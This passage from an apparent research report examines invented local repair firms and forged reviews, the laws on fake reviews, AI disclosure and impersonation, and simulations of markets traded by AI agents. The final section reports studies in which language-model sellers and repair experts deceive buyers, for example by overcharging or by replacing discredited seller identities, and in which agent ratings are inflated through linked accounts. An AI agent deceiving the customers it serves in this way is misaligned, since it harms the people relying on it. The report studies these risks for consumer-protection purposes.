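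Around January 2024, a reviewer called "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 electrical firms in different cities, all of which the company allegedly invented. Several of the reviews described the team as "highly skilled" and "punctual", and one firm replied by thanking "James". Another reviewer, "katie bug", praised heating firms in four cities at about the same time. A duct-cleaning firm supposedly in Pennsylvania had 42 reviews, 16 of them from accounts with Peruvian, Thai or Kenyan email addresses. In Florida, reporters at 10 Investigates found a review praising a Bradenton firm for wiring a basement, though they doubt that Bradenton has any basements.

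A household looking at one firm's page could have noticed the basement, and perhaps the thanks to James. It would have had to look up Lance Smith's other reviews to catch him, and most people in Murphy's survey did not care about a reviewer's other reviews. It could not have seen the email addresses or the customer database.

The forged praise also had to keep outweighing new complaints from real customers. One woman said that after she posted a bad review, a handful of new five-star reviews appeared above it. Another customer said he probably would not have hired a firm with fewer than four stars. A firm needs three five-star reviews for every one-star review to average 4.0, and nine to average 4.6. The Chicago Sun-Times' *West Ridge business accused of bilking millions from unsuspecting customers* (2026) describes one of the heating firms, which had 19 one-star reviews and 45 glowing ones.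 If all 45 gave five stars, the firm's average was 3.8, and it needed 12 more five-star reviews to reach 4.0.

### Which costs AI would lower

Neither complaint alleges that anyone used AI. Lance Smith's reviews date from more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so a chatbot could have written them, but someone filling in a template could have produced the same repeated phrases. The table lists what the scheme needed and how AI might change the cost.

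| What the scheme needed | How the company allegedly got it | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| People to answer calls | Staff, mostly overseas | Much cheaper |
| Text of reviews | Employees, relatives and outside firms | Almost free, and more varied |
| Reviewers' faces | Photographs of real people | Generated faces that belong to nobody |
| Reviewers' accounts | Batches of accounts, some with foreign university addresses | Little change |
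| Local addresses | Other people's premises, or made up | None, since they were already free |
| Local phone numbers | Thousands of numbers | Little change |
| Tradespeople | Contractors found after the customer had booked | Quicker to find, but no cheaper to pay |

The call staff probably did not cost the company much. A former manager told KARE 11 that more than 90 agents in the Philippines answered the calls. If each cost $10,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be $900,000, or about 7% of the company's average annual income in the leaked data. AI callers would make more difference to a forger who could not afford to set up a call centre.

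Replacing the staff with AI would also remove witnesses. The manager resigned in 2023 over the company's practices and gave its data to the reporters and, he says, to the FTC. His human agents also made mistakes. When a KARE 11 reporter stood outside a supposed plumbing firm and called its number, a man who said he worked there mispronounced the name of the street. An AI agent could look up the street, and the voice experiments suggest that many callers would not notice it was a machine.

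Better-written reviews could have avoided mentioning the basement and repeating phrases, but the email addresses would have been the same, and 12 five-star reviews of the company's app would still seem to have come from accounts created at the same internet address. A forger would need more accounts and internet connections to avoid leaving such traces.

The scheme depended most on having qualified people to send, and AI cannot supply them. An AI agent could ring every electrician in the county within minutes, so fewer customers would wait at home for someone who never came. Fewer missed visits would make the deception harder to detect, since most of the one-star reviews seem to have come from missed visits and bad work. A broker that always sent a competent electrician could keep inventing local firms and get few complaints. But competent electricians have other customers and want proper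 pay, and the company allegedly often sent people without the right licence or skills.

Fake listings also save money on advertising. A Chinese business article about the case, *家电维修的坑，为什么全世界都绕不开？* (好望角view, 2026), puts the price of one American plumbing enquiry at about $183. A broker who bought every enquiry at that price and charged $149 for the visit would lose about $34 on each customer before earning anything from the repair. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026) alleges that Premium Home Service also bought advertisements for its invented firms. But free listings make the business much more attractive, and AI can fill in the profiles for as many as Google will accept.

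### Forged standing in seventeenth-century England

Kadens (2019), in *The Dark Side of Reputation*, uses English court records to argue that merchants were often easy to deceive even where traders met face to face and everyone gossiped. This suggests that such a scheme could also work among people who know each other.

In *Hales v. Moxon* (1607), eighteen Suffolk cloth makers had sold 147 cloths, mostly on credit, to Thomas Moxon, a young man none of them seems to have known before. They asked their London agent about him, and the agent asked another agent, who had known Moxon for years and thought him honest. They also asked John Skynner, a merchant who worked closely with Moxon. Skynner said he would trust Moxon with £500, and mentioned property in the north and a possible bride with a dowry of £800. When one of the cloth makers had doubts, Skynner and his partner allegedly scolded him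 for damaging Moxon's good name.

About a year later, Moxon fled abroad owing the cloth makers £1,343. They learned only then that he was not a citizen of London or a member of the Merchant Adventurers, the trading company they had assumed he belonged to. Customs records listed all the exported cloth under the names of Skynner and his partner. The cloth makers could have found all of this out before lending. The court ruled for them, fined the defendants and sentenced Moxon to stand in the pillory.

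Skynner's praise was weak evidence by the standard of Karlan and colleagues, because he exported the cloth and stood to gain from the sales. It also supported more credit than a single recommendation should. The eighteen sellers were owed an average of about £75 each, well below the £500 that Skynner said he would risk, but together they had lent more than two and a half times £500, largely on the word of the same few people.

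Kadens doubts that Moxon planned a fraud. Moxon said that Skynner was helping him while he pursued a costly lawsuit over land in Yorkshire, and that he ran out of money. Kadens finds this account plausible. The case is therefore better evidence of how the sellers came to trust Moxon than of what he intended.

*Brearly v. Moore* (1612) is a closer test of familiarity itself, because the lenders already knew the borrower. William Barkam, a shopkeeper in Thetford, Norfolk, owed his London suppliers £835 and was hiding from them. The suppliers alleged that a wealthier neighbour, Edward Moore, gave him £170 over three trips to use as part payment for new goods. They saw a familiar customer with cash and let him have another £460 on credit, without asking where the money had come from. Moore allegedly kept most of the goods. The suppliers could not learn how Barkam's circumstances had changed just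 by recognising him.

Faking good standing was expensive in these cases. In *Campe v. Llewellyn* (1610), the plaintiffs claimed that a merchant had given his former apprentice a good house and two well-stocked shops in London's Royal Exchange to make him look rich. Kadens suspects that the real fraud was something else, but experienced merchants said they had judged the young man by such appearances. Four centuries later, a firm could allegedly look established by listing a doughnut shop's address.

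Exposure did not reliably ruin cheats either. Moore became mayor of Thetford two years after the suit, and Kadens suggests that cheating Londoners may have improved his reputation in Thetford. The court found the merchant in the Royal Exchange case guilty in a related suit, yet he stayed in business and his guild repeatedly asked him to serve as warden. The condition for honesty in repeat custom assumes that a cheat who keeps the same name loses his later customers, but these men seem to have lost few. Gossip could be harsh, and it sometimes hurt the wrong person. In 1620, a cattle buyer named Grigg complained that neighbours who used to trust his word for £20 or more would hardly accept his written bond for £5, because the man who had cheated him was calling him a cheat.

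These merchants traded between London and the provinces, and Kadens accepts that their world was not closed. A village where everyone had seen the carpenter's work may have been safer. But her cases are evidence against the broader belief that personal contact and gossip are enough protection, because people who had both still preferred a quick recommendation to a slow check.

### Why the cases cannot be counted

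Court records are unusually good evidence of how a deception worked, because investigators can demand a company's customer database and question its staff. Most researchers who study reviews see only what a website displays. But each side tells the court what helps its case. Kadens notes that plaintiffs often alleged this kind of fraud, truly or not, to get into a particular court. The FTC's lawyers also had an incentive to choose the most striking examples from thousands of profiles.

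None of these records shows what share of local firms are fake. Kadens says nobody knows how common commercial fraud was in the period she studies. The figure of 15,000 profiles comes from one company, and to turn it into a rate we would need to know how many repair firms Google listed and how many other companies were doing the same. Counting lawsuits would not help either, because this one covers thousands of invented firms and many deceptions never lead to a suit. Police in Minnesota closed one report about the hijacked plumbing listing as "civil in nature".

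The cases that do reach court are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Customers complained about Premium Home Service because nobody came, or because a basement flooded again the day after the repair. Someone who paid an invented local firm for a fuse board she did not need sees no reason to complain if her lights now work. If 10% of 100 clumsy schemes and 1% of 100 polished ones ended in a lawsuit, the courts would see ten clumsy schemes and one polished one.

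Lawsuits are also slow. The plaintiffs say this scheme began by 2018, and they sued in 2026. If another case took as long, a company that started using AI callers in 2025 would not appear in court until 2033.

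## Rules on fake reviews and on disclosing AI, and how they are enforced

Premium Home Service allegedly began inventing local firms by 2018. The government accuses it of breaking several rules, including a ban on false reviews that took effect only in October 2024. Other laws require businesses to say when a voice or text is artificial, and others forbid posing as somebody else. An imitation can break one of these laws and comply with the rest, so a household's protection depends on what the imitator copied.

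### What the American review rule forbids

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024; 16 CFR Part 465) covers anyone who sells goods or services, including a self-employed electrician. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected offenders, reprints the rule's text. A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether she used the service, or what happened when she did. How much the business must have known to break the rule depends on how it got the review.

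| What the business does | What it must have known |
|---|---|
| Writes, creates or sells a false review | The clause does not say |
| Buys a false review of itself | It knew or should have known that the review was false |
| Gets a false review from its staff or their immediate relatives | The same |
| Pays for praise or for criticism | The clause does not say, and the review need not be false |

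A roofer might tell his AI agent to bring in more work, and the agent might post fake reviews from customers it made up. The clause on writing false reviews does not require that he knew about them. But FTC staff explain in their answers to businesses that courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations, so a roofer who was unaware might only have to stop. The rule does not mention AI agents, though it would be odd if he could avoid it by having software write the reviews.

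The rule seems not to cover false reviews that friends or cousins write as a favour. If an electrician's cousin writes one, the electrician has not written it, bought it or got it from an "immediate relative", which means a spouse, parent, child or sibling. FTC staff may read the rule more broadly, since their template gives "obtaining reviews" from people who were never customers as an example of a violation. The FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices could also apply.

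A wife may praise her husband's firm if she describes her experience truthfully and says clearly that she is related to him. A manager who asks her for the review must tell her to disclose the relationship, and readers must be able to see the disclosure without clicking. The disclosure doesn't change her star rating, however, and the staff warn that insiders' reviews may still be deceptive if they noticeably raise the average.

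A business may reward customers for reviewing it, but may not require the review to be positive or hint that it should be. The staff's example of a forbidden hint is a coupon for customers who say how much they "loved" their visit. The refunds that Amazon sellers offered for five-star reviews would break this clause even if every buyer was happy and the payment was disclosed. The customers who take the money do not break the rule.

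The rule places few duties on platforms. A site that only hosts reviews is not liable under it for false ones and need not check them, even if the site asks customers to post reviews and averages their star ratings. The Amazon data suggested that platforms have mixed incentives to remove fake reviews, and the rule gives them little additional reason to do so. The FTC can still act when a platform itself misleads people. According to Courthouse News, the agency accused Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review site, of inflating its clients' average ratings with ratings collected at purchase, before customers had received anything, and Sitejabber had to stop.

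The FTC also considered a clause against reusing reviews but left its section of the final rule empty. Whoever changed the phone number on Arney Plumbing's listing used genuine reviews of a real plumber, so the clauses on false reviews fit that case badly. The rule also doesn't let private parties sue, so an honest electrician who loses work to a forger has to persuade the FTC to act or find another law to sue under.

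### Who has had to pay

A court can impose up to $53,088 for each violation. If a forged review earned an electrician $600, forging would lose money on average if the chance of paying the full penalty exceeded about 1.1%. Actual cases suggest that both the chance and the payment are much smaller.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls the ten letters that the FTC sent on 22 December 2025 its first public enforcement of the rule. But the FTC had already cited the rule in its *GrowthCave Complaint*, filed in February 2025. The FTC alleged that Growth Cave sold business opportunities with false promises of income, and the case ended in judgments of $48.6 million. The FTC suspended most of the judgment against the operations manager once he paid $35,000, while the two chief executives had to sell assets including a house, a Rolls-Royce and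 a Ferrari. The orders also forbid the defendants from misleading people about testimonials or the use of AI. Reviews were a small part of the case, so little can be inferred from these sums about the penalties for faking them.

The warning letters seem closer to local services. The FTC did not name the recipients, but in its template letter it tells any company in a "multi-office practice group or corporate chain" to inform its other offices, which suggests medical or dental practices. The letter's example of misconduct is paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. Recipients had five business days to describe how they would comply. The letters imposed no penalty, so a firm that forged reviews until its letter arrived could keep what it had already earned, unless the FTC later sued.

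The FTC's case against TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller, is the closest to one involving synthetic personas. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that bots posing as real users had commented on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended all but $750,000 of it, because the company and its owners could not pay more. If there were 3,000 reviews, that is $250 per review, even if none of the payment was for the company's unsupported health claims. The maximum penalty for 3,000 violations would be $159 million.

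More cases followed in the autumn. On 13 October, Newsroom America reported that a court had halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of cheating victims of sexual blackmail with false promises of help and deceptive reviews. On 22 October, the FTC (2026) announced a suit against the operators of passport websites over government impersonation and fake reviews. *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams* (Diaz, 2026) puts their takings at more than $40 million. In November, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several complaints, including that it suppressed bad reviews, according to Newsroom America. Some review cases do not rest on the 2024 rule, because the FTC Act already banned deception.

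In most of these cases, the reviews supported a larger alleged fraud. A competent roofer who invents ten customers causes no such losses, and few people would complain about him. Ten letters and a handful of lawsuits can have reached very few forgers, judging by the traffic in the Facebook groups that He and colleagues watched. The suit against Premium Home Service is the main exception for home repairs.

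### Why the FTC dropped its order against Rytr

Punishing people who write fake reviews one at a time is slow, so the FTC also tried to restrict a tool they might use. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and from April 2021 one of its 43 templates generated reviews. A subscriber entered keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. In September 2024, the commissioners voted 3–2 to accuse the company of breaking the FTC Act, according to National Law Review.

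The majority argued that the drafts contained specific details with no basis in what the subscriber had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if posted. It also argued that readers could not protect themselves because the drafts looked genuine, and that the template had little or no legitimate use. According to the complaint, as recorded in the Federal Register (2024), 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

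The FTC set the ban aside in December 2025 by a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's agreement. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was by then the FTC's chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier has been liable for its customers' deception: it produced the deceptive material itself, sold something inherently deceptive, or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to deceive. The commissioners found that the complaint established none of these. It did not allege that anyone had published a draft, and it conceded that an editable first draft could help an honest reviewer.

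They also gave a political reason, which was that the Trump administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC added in its announcement that condemning a service because somebody could misuse it is inconsistent with the law. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

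The missing evidence of publication was a serious weakness in the original case. The pencil comparison is less persuasive, because a pencil does not add a detail about a repair that never happened. The usage figures imply at least 380,000 drafts, even if the groups overlap. No customer has 10,000 experiences to describe, though an agency might draft reviews for many real customers. Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, also pointed out that the complaint did not specify how long the heavy users took to generate their drafts. A future complaint would be much stronger if it matched a supplier's records to published forgeries and showed that the supplier had noticed them.

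Reversing the ban on Rytr probably had little effect on the supply of forged reviews. The ban covered only that company, and only its services dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews, while any general chatbot can write a review when asked. Businesses that publish false reviews are still liable, whichever tool they use.

### Stricter duties on review sites in Britain and Europe

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further. Since April 2025, it has banned submitting or commissioning a fake review, defined as one that claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. It also bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews, so a British case against a tool like Rytr's would start from a different question, namely whether the tool facilitates them. Most importantly, anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate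 steps to prevent and remove fakes.

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the act, can itself decide that a firm has broken it and impose a fine of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In January 2025, under the earlier law, Google promised the authority that it would put warnings, much like Yelp's alerts, on the profiles of British businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, and switch off new reviews for repeat offenders. For a local firm that depends on its Google profile, these measures may matter more than a distant prospect of a fine.

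European Union law has explicitly banned false reviews and endorsements since May 2022. A trader that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check, and any trader that shows reviews must explain whether and how it checks them. A site can therefore comply with these two requirements by saying that it does not check its reviews. An older item on the same list of banned practices forbids traders to pose as consumers, which covers a trader posing as an invented neighbour.

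### Duties to say that a voice or text is artificial

A disclosure law requires that people know a machine is making the forger's claims, but it does not regulate the claims themselves. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design conversational AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. An exception covers cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Because listeners did so badly in the voice experiments, a provider should not rely on that exception for a fluent phone agent.

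Article 50 also requires systems that generate sound, images or text to mark their output in a way software can detect, unless they only help with ordinary editing. Anyone who uses a deepfake, a convincing artificial imitation of a real person or event, must disclose it. The duty to label text visibly is much narrower. It covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

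Under the act, all these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output, but it left the date for conversations unchanged. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, requires much more proof. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, with the intent to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law does not cover telephone calls, and it may not cover an undisclosed bot whose messages are otherwise accurate. Under a 2025 Maine law, the test is instead whether a reasonable consumer might think they are dealing with a person.

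The main American law on AI voice calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A business generally needs a customer's consent before making such a call to her mobile phone, and written consent if it is selling something. She can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FTC's review rule doesn't give customers a right to sue.

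In August 2024 the FCC proposed also requiring callers to announce an AI voice at the start of a call. Its existing ruling has become less secure, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the act. The law also covers only calls that a business makes, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that answers the electrician's phone.

### Bans on posing as somebody else

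The FTC's impersonation rule, also from 2024, forbids posing as a government agency or a business. It lets the agency seek both refunds and civil penalties in federal court (Retail Consumer Products Law, 2026). Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, the FTC had obtained more than $80 million for consumers and taken down 19 websites since the rule took effect. All 19 sites had posed as the FTC itself, so the count doesn't show how well the rule protects local businesses such as plumbers.

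It should apply to a caller who pretends to work for the household's usual electrical firm, or to someone who puts his own number on a real plumber's listing. MyChesCo's *FTC Sues Mercury Marketing for Allegedly Impersonating Treatment Clinics* describes a similar method, in which the defendants allegedly used the names of specific addiction clinics in Google ads to divert patients to their own clinics.

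The impersonation rule is harder to apply to an invented firm, because the forger has not taken a real business's identity. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* lists the FTC Act, the review rule and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (a financial privacy law) as the laws in the Premium Home Service complaint, but not the impersonation rule.

Another gap is the impersonation of private individuals. In 2024, the FTC asked for comments on extending the rule to include it, which would have covered cloned voices of relatives, according to a news story carried by techyes. Two years later, Retail Consumer Products Law still described the rule as covering the impersonation of government agencies and businesses. Someone who imitates a neighbour may commit fraud or break other laws, but does not seem to break this rule unless they also pose as a business.

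On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a different extension of its impersonation rule, to cover platforms that promote impersonation scams. In its notice, the FTC said that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). The FTC proposed no specific wording in the announcement, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026), and may take another action instead. A rule about advertising would also not cover free map listings, which were central to the alleged scheme in Chicago.

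### A receptionist, a neighbour and a polished review

The table applies these laws to three imitations of familiarity.

| | AI receptionist that remembers a customer | Invented neighbour who recommends a roofer | Real customer's review polished by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on false reviews | Do not apply | Broken, if the roofer is behind her | Not broken, if the facts stay true |
| Duties to disclose AI | Apply in the EU, but only patchily in the US | Apply in California if the operator means to deceive | No visible label required |
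| Bans on impersonation | Not broken, if it works for the real firm | Probably not broken, since she copies nobody | Do not apply |

An AI receptionist can comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act by introducing itself as the firm's AI assistant. It can then ask a customer about her hall light and her daughter's exams without saying that it got these details from the customer file. In the United States, the firm needs a customer's consent for the agent to call her, and a friendly question that leads to an offer of work probably counts as selling.

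The invented neighbour breaks the American review rule most clearly when she posts on a review site. A neighbourhood group might not be "dedicated in whole or in part" to reviews, as the rule's definition requires. But the rule also bans false testimonials, which are promotional messages that people are likely to mistake for a customer's real experience, and her post fits that description. The TruHeight case is a partial precedent because the bots commented on the company's own pages, and it was settled, so no court decided how far the rule extends.

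The review rule's definition of a testimonial includes spoken statements and a person's "identifying personal characteristics". A call that clones a real neighbour's voice to praise the roofer's work on her house might therefore break that rule, even though the impersonation rule does not protect her. It is uncertain whether one private call counts as a promotional message. The household that received the call would have a simpler claim under the FCC's ruling if it could find the caller.

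In the third case, a customer asks a chatbot to improve her clumsy but honest review. Under the FTC's reasoning in Rytr, this is a legitimate use, and the EU exempts assistive editing even from the hidden mark. The review becomes false if the chatbot adds that the electrician arrived within the hour when he came the next day. The American rule does not make an ordinary customer liable for posting that error. The electrician could be liable if his own agent wrote the draft and sent it to her to post, because his business would then have created the false statement.

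### What happens when sellers admit to using AI

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence on how disclosing AI affects sales. The study randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive sales calls from people or from a voice bot. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as experienced staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot considered it less knowledgeable and less caring, though it followed the same script.

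The fall was smaller when the bot disclosed that it was a bot later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI since then, so the same disclosure might cause a smaller fall now. These were also unexpected sales calls about loans, so people had reason to end them quickly. A customer who rings her electrician because the kitchen has no power may not care whether a person or a bot takes the booking.

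Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) found much greater acceptance in a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants. Of those who could choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent, 78% chose the AI. The contrast with sales calls may arise partly because applicants want something from the caller and customers do not. Mozafari and colleagues' *Trust Me, I'm a Bot* (2022) found that disclosure reduced trust when the service was very important to the customer, but helped the company when the chatbot failed, perhaps because people expect less of a bot. Fixing a burst pipe is very important to the customer, so a plumber may have more to lose by disclosing than a shop that answers questions about opening hours.

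Disclosure can also fail to make a message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI expert had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Most people believed the labels, but the message changed their views by about the same amount in each group. *Digital Lyrebirds* reached a similar conclusion about cloned voices. The labelling experiment, like the Reddit one, tested arguments rather than recommendations. A label should reduce trust more when it reveals that the neighbour making a recommendation is invented, but the person operating her is the least likely to add one.

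AI labels can hurt honest people too. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made readers believe headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. A similar label on the polished review would make readers give the electrician less credit for work he really did.

These results make it unlikely that sellers will disclose without being forced to. Suppose a firm's undisclosed agent wins 100 jobs with a profit of 50 each. If disclosure reduced its sales as much as it reduced those of Luo's bot, the firm would win about 20 jobs and lose 4,000 in profit, so it will stay silent unless it expects to lose more by doing so. Fear of being found out gives firms some reason to disclose. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people trusted those who admitted using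 AI less than those who said nothing, but that trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use. If admitting it costs a firm 20 and exposure costs 50, silence has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Listeners in Barrington's study often missed clones, and those who only suspect a clone have not exposed the firm.

Honest sellers who employ people cannot solve the problem by advertising that they do. An electrician who answers his own phone can say that he is human, but a forger's AI agent can make the same claim.

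A legal duty to disclose AI changes the behaviour only of firms that obey the law. Suppose that of every 1,000 callers, 500 are honest people, 400 are AI agents working for honest firms, and 100 are forgers' agents. Without a law, nobody discloses anything and 10% of callers are forgers' agents. If the honest firms comply, 400 households learn that their caller is an AI, but forgers' agents make up 17% of the 600 callers who disclose nothing. A caller who doesn't mention AI is therefore more likely to be a forger's agent than before the law, yet households may conclude that such a caller is less likely to be one. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers became more inclined to believe the false ones without a warning.

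## Simulations and records of markets where software agents trade

An AI agent looking for an electrician on a household's behalf cannot recognise his face or remember how he behaved on the last job. It has only listings, prices, ratings and any other records it can reach. Markets where software already buys and sells therefore give some idea of how reputation works without familiarity. The evidence from them is also unusually complete, because researchers know which sellers are cheating in a simulation, and agents that trade on blockchains (shared public ledgers) leave a record of every payment and rating. But these agents mostly sell digital services, and none of the studies below covers an agent hiring a tradesperson.

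### A used-car market with one deceiver

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market over 50 rounds, with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all run by language models. Sellers know the quality of their cars and write the descriptions. Each buyer sees up to five listings, with the price and the seller's reputation, and can buy at most one car. After buying, it learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among the last ten it received.

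A single deceiver controlled none, three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. It sold only poor cars, worth $5,000 each, but described them as better, using a different writing style for each seller. When one of its sellers' reputations fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

With three false sellers, the deceiver took less than 5% of revenue, whichever of three leading models did the buying. With nine, it took 10–17%, far below its 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the false listings. They also bought less, with bids falling from about ten a round to six, although there were also fewer honestly listed cars to buy.

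The buyers could have done better by paying more attention to reputations. Honest sellers' reputations stayed nearly perfect while those of false sellers fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues then instructed buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and each description against the seller's reputation. With six false sellers, these instructions cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

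The starting reputation of 0.8 made whitewashing easy, because a new false seller looked much better than the one it replaced. A buyer could have avoided these new sellers by insisting on 0.9, but honest sellers also started at 0.8, so if all buyers had done this from the first round, nobody could have sold a car. The test ran each setting only three times, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

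*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which deposits reduced deception more than ratings alone. The sellers, run by the older model GPT-4o, earned 4 by honestly selling a good item and 6 by passing off a bad one as good. With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales in an average run were deceptive. When sellers could back their claims with a deposit, the number fell to 14 of 462.

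A seller who falsely described a bad item as good lost a deposit of 8 if the buyer challenged the claim. If the chance of a challenge is p, cheating earns 6 − 8p on average, so honesty earns more once p exceeds 25%. Buyers in this market learned the true quality after every purchase, which made it easy to challenge a false claim. A household that has bought an unnecessary fuse board might never challenge the electrician, and then the deposit would not deter him. Deposits also did little to reduce deception when Lei and colleagues told sellers they were in a price war.

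### Repairs bought and sold by agents

The simulation most like a repair job is Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A big repair costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a small repair costs 2 and solves only a small one. A customer whose problem is solved gains 10 minus the price, and one who stays out of the market earns 1.6. An expert can cheat by doing a small repair on a big problem, or by charging for a big repair after doing a small one.

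Four experts and four customers traded for 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise experts they had used before, while in others the experts' labels changed every round. Customers never saw how an expert had treated anyone else, so the simulation tests repeat business rather than public reviews. The table compares the agents with people who played the same game in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

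| Experts | Big problems given a small repair, experts not recognisable | The same, experts recognisable | Customers per active expert, experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 1.5 |
| Agents with no stated goal | Almost 100% | 87% | 3.1 |
| Agents told to maximise their own income | 100% | 100% | 2.7 |
| Agents told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Agents told to maximise joint income | 6% | 3% | 3.1 |

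Being recognisable made agents with no stated goal somewhat more honest, as it did people, but these agents still cheated most customers with big problems. It did not make agents told to maximise their own income more honest, because customers kept hiring them. These experts charged about 4.1 and solved only small problems, so a customer could expect to gain 5 − 4.1 = 0.9 from a visit, less than the 1.6 from staying away. Customers still hired an expert 78% of the time.

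Erlei and Meub also report that recognition reduced customers' total income from 160 to 55 when experts were self-interested, but raised it from 103 to 184 when experts had no stated goal. Much of this difference may be due to chance. Self-interested experts gave every big problem a small repair and charged nearly the same with or without recognition, so customers' income depended mainly on how many of them happened to have small problems. The published averages imply that about 69% of visits were for small problems without recognition and 48% with it. The rates of cheating are therefore better evidence than the incomes.

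The customer agents chose mainly by price, so most of them went to the same expert. If many households in a town used similar agents, the agents might all contact the cheapest electrician, who could not do all the work. The customer agents also failed to consider which of the two repairs would be more profitable for the expert at the prices charged. This may explain why letting them verify which repair they had received did not reliably help, although it does help human customers.

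Instructing experts to be fair nearly eliminated this form of cheating, but a household cannot see the instructions given to an electrician's agent. Households might find it easier to rely on liability. In a one-round version, every customer entered the market when experts were required to solve the problem, though experts without social goals still overcharged. The simulation enforced this rule automatically, but a real household would have to prove that the repair was inadequate.

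### Ratings that cost less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where agents can list their services and receive ratings. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on others soon after. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. The account that owns an agent cannot rate it, but any other account can, even without having bought anything, so owners can rate their own agents by opening a second account.

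The researchers looked for such accounts by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. A new account needs a little money to pay transaction fees, so someone who opens fifty accounts will probably fund them all from one place. The researchers flagged reviewers who shared a first funder, even when their accounts were on different blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
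| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without a rating if these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The share of reviewers flagged depends partly on how operators divide the work between accounts. BNB Smart Chain has the lowest share, but 20 accounts with the same funder wrote about three quarters of the chain's ratings. On Base, one operator used 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one then went unused.

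Removing flagged ratings often leaves an agent with none because most agents had only a few. On Base, the average rated agent had about four. If 92.6% of ratings were flagged at random, an agent with four would lose them all 74% of the time. The actual share of agents left with none is higher, probably because flagged reviewers often rated agents that nobody else had rated.

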